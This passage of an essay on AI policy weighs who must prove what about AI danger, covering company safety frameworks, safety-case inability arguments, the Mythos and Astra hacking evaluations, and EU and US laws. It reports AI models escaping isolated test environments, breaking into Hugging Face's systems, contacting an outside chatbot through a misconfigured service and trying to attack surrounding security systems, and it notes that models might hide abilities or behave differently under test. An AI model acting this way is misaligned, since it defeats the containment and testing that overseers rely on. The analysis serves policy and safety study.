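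A better argument, from Casper and colleagues, is that some rules produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 measures, such as registering powerful models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

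Without such rules, some of the evidence may never exist. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. When a company follows this advice, both the company and everyone else have less written evidence of danger.

Mistakes in process rules usually do little harm. If officials set the threshold for registration too low, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. Critics might also worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. But a register of models doesn't stop an epidemic, and a government could collect reports for years instead of acting on them.

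Part of their criticism concerned a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted strong evidence of the risks before governments adopted highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposals too vague to use and objected that it did not disclose five authors' industry ties. Bommasani and a larger group published a more specific proposal in 2025. In the Stanford HAI interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, he explains that policy can itself help produce evidence faster.

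Bommasani and his co-authors want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices and track harms after release. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who may have to get around a model's safeguards to find out how easily criminals could misuse it. Doing so usually breaks the company's terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit. They also mention tobacco and fossil fuels as cases in which companies exploited uncertainty, so they and their critics agree about much of the history and many of the remedies.

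They also suggest deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response. Someone who expects AI to help novices make viruses next year and someone who expects it never will could agree today on what a government should do if a trial showed that it did. This would make it harder for anyone to raise the standard of evidence once the results were in.

The invented example shows when it is worth paying for evidence. Suppose a monitoring programme costs 0.2 and extends the warning from two years to three, so that late preparation averts 15% of the loss instead of 10%. The expected loss from monitoring and then waiting is 0.2 + 171*p*. This is lower than the expected loss from waiting without monitoring if *p* is above 2%, and lower than that from preparing now if *p* is below about 3.8%. If *p* is higher than 3.8%, society should prepare without waiting for the monitoring results, although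 it might still want them for other decisions.

### Smoke without an alarm

These calculations assume that people will recognise the warning and respond to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that they probably won't. He began with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

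The students in groups could see the smoke as well as anyone. Yudkowsky thought they were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know it is acceptable to leave. He expected no such signal for AGI. He thought leading researchers would keep saying it was decades away, and people who worried sooner would keep feeling embarrassed, until very late.

He also described asking a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. By the end of 2019, language models were scoring about 90%. Yudkowsky argued that people who felt sure about the next few decades had trouble saying anything definite about the next two years.

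Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that this is the wrong way to think about public discussion of AI. People often start to take a danger seriously without any single event making it respectable. Concern about climate change, for example, grew as evidence accumulated and people argued about it. She thought an alarm was only one of many ways to help a group get over its hesitation.

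Grace is right that people can act without an alarm, but her example also suggests they may act too slowly, since scientists took about eighty years to agree about climate change. Yudkowsky claims more than his evidence supports. The smoke experiment observed strangers for a few minutes, while governments have years and can pay people to look for signs of danger.

With two years of warning, the disagreement has a fairly small effect on the invented threshold. Acting now is better if the probability of danger is above 3.2% when people always respond to the warning, about 2.5% when they respond half the time, and 2% when they never respond. Someone who puts the danger at 10% should prepare now in all three cases. The disagreement matters more with four years of warning, because a society that could rely on the warning would have good reason to wait even at 9%.

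### The warning about Mythos

AI hacking shows what warning of a dangerous ability can look like. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, as Fox recalls in *5 Takes on Mythos*. By February 2026, the next edition was describing real attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking skills on increasingly hard tasks since 2023. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, models released during 2025 were already capable of sophisticated hacking, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement in February 2026.

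On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

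Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, extends the trend since early 2025, and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Anyone relying on the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026. Danger can also appear suddenly when capabilities improve steadily. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend once its larger size is taken into account, but that it still crossed a threshold beyond which cyber skills become frightening.

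A seven-month surprise would matter for slow preparations. In the invented example, it would cut a two-year warning to 17 months and lower the threshold for acting now from 3.2% to 2.7%.

Epoch AI is less sure how much Mythos Preview improved hacking in practice. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a way of using the flaw to break in. The benchmarks mostly measure how well models build exploits, and Mythos Preview was clearly much better at this than earlier models. The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

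Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Still, Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview wastes less of people's time, because it can often confirm a flaw is real by building an exploit for it.

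So the warning was not clear, even to people who follow AI closely. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had caused no catastrophe. But some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video about Mythos Preview had alarmed some viewers, reconsidered in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and gave a 50% chance that they had been overstated.

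Yudkowsky could cite this as smoke that people went on arguing about. But the companies in Project Glasswing acted before the argument ended. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud business found ways to strengthen code that it had already tested heavily.

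They had about nine weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In nine weeks, a large company can find many flaws and repair the worst of them, though the repairs protect users only once they install them. That is much too short a time for a small hospital to replace old software or train security staff.

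Anthropic also created those nine weeks by choosing to hold the model back. A less careful company might have released it at once, leaving defenders with only the earlier, weaker signs. Governments that rely on a warning are therefore relying partly on the restraint of whichever company first builds such a model.

### Choosing what to prepare

A government that starts preparing early still has to choose what to work on, and it may not know which paradigm the danger will come from. Thorstad warned that safety techniques for one kind of AI might be useless for the next. In his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to work on existing methods anyway. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that people build by extending known techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

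Christiano thought this was plausible enough to plan for, though he did not claim it was certain. He also thought researchers could make more progress on it because they had real systems to study. If AGI came soon, it would more likely come from known methods, since there would be little time to invent others. People would also have the least time to prepare in that case. He hoped that some of the work would carry over if the paradigm changed. If researchers found that they could not make such systems safe, that would be useful to know too.

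His own later work supports the argument. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train neural networks on people's judgments of their behaviour, using simulated robots and video games. Developers later used the same approach on systems that looked very different, training language models to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The approach also helped turn language models into popular products, which may have brought more powerful models sooner, so its benefit to safety is less clear.

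Toby Ord thinks nobody knows when AI will transform the world (*Broad Timelines*, Forethought, 2026). His median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He compares an official who picks the most convenient date in such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to resolve. He expects it to last until shortly before the events, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. He wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it.

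But Ord thinks specialists in AI safety may already be neglecting work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Early work on AI safety also has an advantage because fewer people are doing it now than probably will be later. Even so, he guesses that a five-to-ten-year project would be a person's best option about half the time.

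These calculations depend heavily on the forecast. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier, and someone who now sees a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years would count only 40% of the book's value. That could still be enough if the book would otherwise be three times as useful as the next best project.

Ord's advice partly conflicts with Christiano's. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Ord expects different leaders, different companies and perhaps different core technologies, so he would rely less on plans that closely fit today's world. Society can follow both pieces of advice by having some researchers study language models while others work on things that would help with any paradigm, such as the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. This makes sense because the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than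 the next few on a crowded one. An individual researcher can't split her time as easily and may do better to specialise.

RAND, an American research organisation, applied similar reasoning to national strategy in September 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its proposal in *Import AI 473*. RAND lists seven strategies the United States might eventually need, ranging from leading AI development while suppressing rivals to a verifiable worldwide halt. In the most desperate one, the government builds isolated settlements where some people could survive. The best choice depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how close the danger is, whether countries can cooperate to restrain development and whether people can coexist with very powerful AI. RAND therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the government invests now in keeping its choices open.

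Much of this spending would be useful under several of the strategies. It would fund safety research, monitoring of advanced AI at home and abroad, regulators who understand the technology, and emergency plans. An earlier RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* by Mazarr and Agachi (2025), also ends with several "no-regret steps". Clark concludes that the government would have to spend a lot of money merely to preserve its options, and he thinks it now mostly tries to go faster.

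Some of these options conflict. A country that races ahead to dominate its rivals gives them a reason to race too, which makes a joint halt harder to negotiate. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race would itself endanger the United States. Other options will be available only if someone works on them early. If governments decide in 2030 that they want a halt, they will be able to check that everyone has stopped only if engineers have already built and tested a way to do so.

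## Who has had to prove what in company rules and law

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards to models because tests had left it unclear whether the models were dangerous. Most laws have required less of developers, and one recent proposal would put nearly the whole burden of proof on the government.

### A risk Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, bases the protections around a model on the model's abilities. In May 2025 the policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that month that a model needed stronger protections, called ASL-3, if it had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that it was "sufficiently far below" one.

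A new model was presumed to need ASL-3, and only Anthropic could rebut that presumption, with test results showing that the model was well short of the threshold. It did so for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it released under its ordinary protections. It could not do so for its next model, Claude Opus 4, which performed clearly better on the key tests. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because, as it wrote in its report on the decision, it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard.

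The new protections included classifiers, programs that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow range of information about such weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. To stop thieves from copying the model, the company used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its computers. Because a model is an enormous file, this limit would make copying it slow and the theft easier to catch.

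If these protections were unnecessary, they did fairly little harm. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic said it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires those protections. It had begun building them earlier, when it released Sonnet 3.7, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. The policy probably explains that early work too, since a company that might be unable to show that its next model is safe enough needs the safeguards ready by the release date. But Anthropic also described the decision as caution that its policy "allows", so it might have done the same without the rule. Anthropic also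 developed the model, tested it and judged the results itself.

### The same doubt at OpenAI

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution.

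Fortune (2025) describes the safeguards that followed. ChatGPT Agent refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the new system performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. If so, the High rating probably came more from a change in how OpenAI handled doubt than from new evidence of danger. This is one of the clearer cases in which the placement of the burden of proof changed what a company prepared.

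OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August 2025. Bloomberg reported that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). OpenAI had extended this presumption of risk from one finished product to models it had yet to release. That comes close to a presumption about a paradigm, though OpenAI could still set it aside for a particular model after testing it.

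### How an inability argument works

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to make an inability argument, which holds that a particular system is safe because it lacks the skills to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out its standard form. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Companies in six British industries already use safety cases.

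Clymer and colleagues illustrate the possible arguments that an AI system is safe with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant, and a control argument is that he is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that he could steal the diamond but doesn't. A deference argument is that the head of the security company says the diamond is safe, which for AI would mean relying on the word of a trustworthy AI adviser.

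For a biological weapon, an inability argument would have these steps:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which people could use an unrestricted copy of the model to make the weapon.
2. Nobody can safely test whether the model can help build a real weapon, so the team designs proxy tasks, such as answering more than half of a set of questions about weapon development. A model that fails the proxy tasks should be unable to help with the real one.
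3. The developer trains the model on examples of people doing the proxy tasks, and the model still fails.
4. Training of this kind reliably brings out any ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as people are using it.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses.

This is a ceiling claim about a single model. The developer has to rule out every improvement users could make to it, but not every future improvement to the paradigm. The claim is easier to support because the model already exists and the argument covers a limited period. The claim also concerns an ability that could cause harm, whereas most ceiling claims about language models concern general intelligence.

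Weak testing can undermine every step. The proxy tasks may leave out a skill that matters. In the third step, the model might fail because the developer used too few examples, or because the examples left out a method that would have worked. A sufficiently advanced model might hide an ability on purpose. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when the fourth step holds. After release, a model might learn from its users, or someone with a copy might train it further. Users also write software that guides a model through a task or connects it to other tools, and no red team will think of the best version before users do.

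Even an honest test can miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer, testers who let it try 20 times have a 36% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who can let it try 100 times is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. Repeated failures in a test therefore suggest only that successes are uncommon, although one success is enough to show that the model has the ability.

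What happens after those 20 failures depends on the burden of proof. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, they have no evidence and the company can release it, so weak testing is convenient for the company. If the company has to show that the model is not dangerous, 20 failures should be too few, which gives it a reason to test thoroughly. But it has that reason only if the standard of proof is high enough for someone to reject a weak test, which is a problem when the company judges its own tests.

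The number of steps also matters because, as Ord and colleagues argued about long safety arguments, each step adds another chance of a mistake. If each of the six steps is 95% likely to be right, and mistakes in them are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% when the argument fails, the overall chance is at least 1.3%, thirteen times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

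Clymer and colleagues' main remedy is a margin of safety. Testers can try easier versions of a task, and if the model fails those too, moderate errors in the testing matter less. Anthropic required such a margin when it said a model must be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Clymer and colleagues also want outside experts to write a "risk case" against each model, so that regulators hear the argument for danger as well as the developer's argument for safety.

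Inability arguments will become less useful as models improve. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, and that later ones will argue that systems with dangerous abilities will not use them to cause unacceptable harm.

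### When the argument ran out for Astra

OpenAI reached that point with hacking in August 2026. The top level of its framework, "Critical", covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without human help. It also covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

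On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted its access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions for risky behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown.

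More testing confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100% on a test of building exploits for known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), making it the first model to receive that rating.

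OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious damage, so it had to argue that neither criminals nor the model itself would use Astra's abilities to cause it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

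OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests, which left those to other safeguards. A model that never cheats in a test might behave differently elsewhere, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested.

In July, during a hacking test, OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk.

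The burden of proof therefore explains the restrictions that OpenAI placed on Astra on 7 August, and the break-in explains the two-week pause. The causes of the broader security improvements are harder to separate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, notes that OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks, with safeguards deliberately lowered. Those escapes gave the company good reason to improve its security whatever its framework required.

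### What the companies require now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that a safety case for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

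OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current system. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

By default, a model stays at its current stage, and OpenAI's own staff must present evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards to change that. An internal advisory group can review the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations, so the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough also want to release the product.

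OpenAI relies on different arguments at different stages. During research, it says it cannot yet depend on a model's good behaviour alone, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Employees then use the model, which has access to the internet and the company's code, so its behaviour matters more. This is roughly the progression from control to trustworthiness that Clymer and colleagues predicted.

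OpenAI's containment has failed once since the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 September, an AI agent in training exploited a badly configured internet service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI made these improvements after a failure, so they are evidence of learning from accidents more than of the effect of a burden of proof.

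Anthropic loosened its rule in 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped an earlier commitment about when the company would hold back a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken promise. Anthropic now places more emphasis on publishing its safety plans and Risk Reports about its models. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also includes procedures for outside review. Anthropic says that since April, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

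The revised policy makes it easier for outsiders to examine the company's reasoning, but it specifies less about what happens if that reasoning is unconvincing. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the transparency but notes that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI would rather a company admit its limits than retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

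### The burden in five laws and bills

A company can lower a burden of proof it set for itself, but changing a law requires more people to agree. The five laws and bills in this table start from very different presumptions.

| Law or bill | Presumption | Who can rebut it, and how | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52** | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high-impact capabilities" | The developer, with well-supported arguments that this model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | The developer has to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
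| **California's SB 1047** (vetoed in 2024) | A developer may release a large model if it takes reasonable care to prevent disasters | The state's attorney general, by proving in court that it did not | The model stays on the market |
| **California's SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | A developer may release a model | Nobody can block a release under this law, but the attorney general can seek fines for broken safety or reporting rules | The developer pays no fine |
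| **Anthropic's draft federal bill** (2026) | A developer may release a model | The government, by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The release goes ahead |
| **The Sanders and Casar bill** (2026) | Systems with certain listed traits are too dangerous to allow | Nobody; evidence that a particular system is safe does not lift the ban | The ban applies |

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

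The EU rule treats a model's computing power as a sign of its ability, and its ability as a sign of risk. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the definition doesn't depend on any particular harm. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. If the developer argues that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk and the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model counts as posing one.

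To rebut the presumption, a developer has to make something close to an inability argument. A company that used enormous computing power inefficiently might show that its model performs much worse than the leading ones. A general claim that language models have a ceiling would not help, because the arguments have to concern the model's specific characteristics. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it then bears the burden of justifying the decision on the basis of the model's capabilities or impact.

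Under the Act, a developer that can't rebut the presumption has to do more testing and reporting, but no developer has to prove that its model is safe before releasing it. A mistaken presumption therefore does much less harm than a mistaken ban would.

The law has clearly changed what companies write about safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces risks from the models covered by the EU rules and California's new law. It is less clear whether the law also changed the safeguards. TensorFeed, a technology site, observed that OpenAI was announcing no new safety values, only that its existing ones were now tied to statute.

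### California's veto and the law that followed

An early version of California's SB 1047 came close to requiring an inability argument. As Clymer and colleagues describe it, developers would have provided a "positive safety determination" that a model had no hazardous capabilities, but the bill left unclear what evidence would be enough. Legislators later replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care. The final bill would still have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster.

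Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities were developing. This put the burden of proof on people who wanted regulation, and California would have no such law until they met it. Yet Newsom also wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He had other objections, including the bill's focus on the largest models regardless of how people used them, so it is unclear whether he would have signed it if he had not demanded this evidence.

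Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggested satisfying both of Newsom's wishes by agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence, as Bommasani and his co-authors also proposed. For example, a company whose model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons would have to show that a determined attacker could not get such advice from it. Under this approach, a model is presumed harmless until a test shows otherwise, and the burden of proof then moves to the developer. Companies have to make a plan and keep testing in the meantime, but face no other restrictions unless the ability appears.

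The article argued that the law should make companies write such commitments and keep them, but should not specify their content. Without such a law, it warned, companies would ignore their promises under competitive pressure. Waiting for a model to show the ability before starting to legislate might take another 24 months. The argument was also about lead time, since agreeing on a response in advance leaves less to do during the warning period.

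After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on advanced AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on their work in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it is strictest for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

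SB 53 mainly requires developers to provide information and doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. A large developer may even weaken its published plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Newsom's demand for evidence helped produce this focus on information through the report he commissioned. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to adopt process rules of this sort quickly. But a state that receives an alarming report still needs some other legal power to keep the model off the market.

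### Talk of a plateau after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had expected. Two days later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels, whereas people had predicted that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

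Sacks had a reasonable point about one company suddenly pulling far ahead. But similar scores at several companies do not show that their models have reached a limit. Nor do they show that the risk from weapons or hacking is low, since several companies might then reach a dangerous ability at about the same time. Meanwhile, OpenAI was treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as potentially able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

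Krishnan's conclusion was too strong for the evidence. One disappointing product might be a reasonable basis for expecting AGI later, but it can't prove that AGI isn't near. Exactly a year after GPT-5's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra.

The administration's opposition to AI regulation began before this belief in a plateau, so the belief did not cause it. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025. That summer, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two weeks before GPT-5, called for removing regulations that slowed AI development. But the administration had not dismissed every danger, since the plan also called for the government to test advanced models for security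 risks and for orders of synthetic DNA to be screened.

The remarks about GPT-5 gave the administration another argument for a policy it already had. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Its stated reasons were the cost to companies of following many different state rules and the need for American leadership in AI. Neither reason depends on a plateau in AI progress.

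### Opposite burdens in Washington

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, argued that developers should have to monitor their models for misbehaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". He wanted the strictest rules to apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support, and said the recent jump in AI abilities had led it to reconsider.

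OpenAI later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the exact limits or how a developer would pass the first check. Like the Wingspread statement, the proposal puts the burden on the developer without setting a standard of proof.

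In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

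Anthropic wanted the government to meet a much higher standard of proof than it had set for itself in 2025. It added protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a risk, but a government with the same test results could not have blocked the model under the draft bill. A court would want evidence that a catastrophe was likely and imminent, and by the time officials had that evidence, there might be little time left to prepare. Still, governments can abuse a low standard of proof, as Kaplow warned, which is a good reason to demand more of them. A lower standard for requiring tests and safeguards, and a higher one for a ban, would address both concerns.

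Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Developers and officials would no longer have to argue about whether a system was safe, only whether it had one of the traits. That would avoid the problem of weak safety testing, but it would also stop developers from presenting good evidence that a system was harmless.

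If the list of traits is too broad, the law would ban useful systems that pose little danger, and the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A list that is too narrow would miss systems with dangerous skills it doesn't include. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, a priority for the next Congress.
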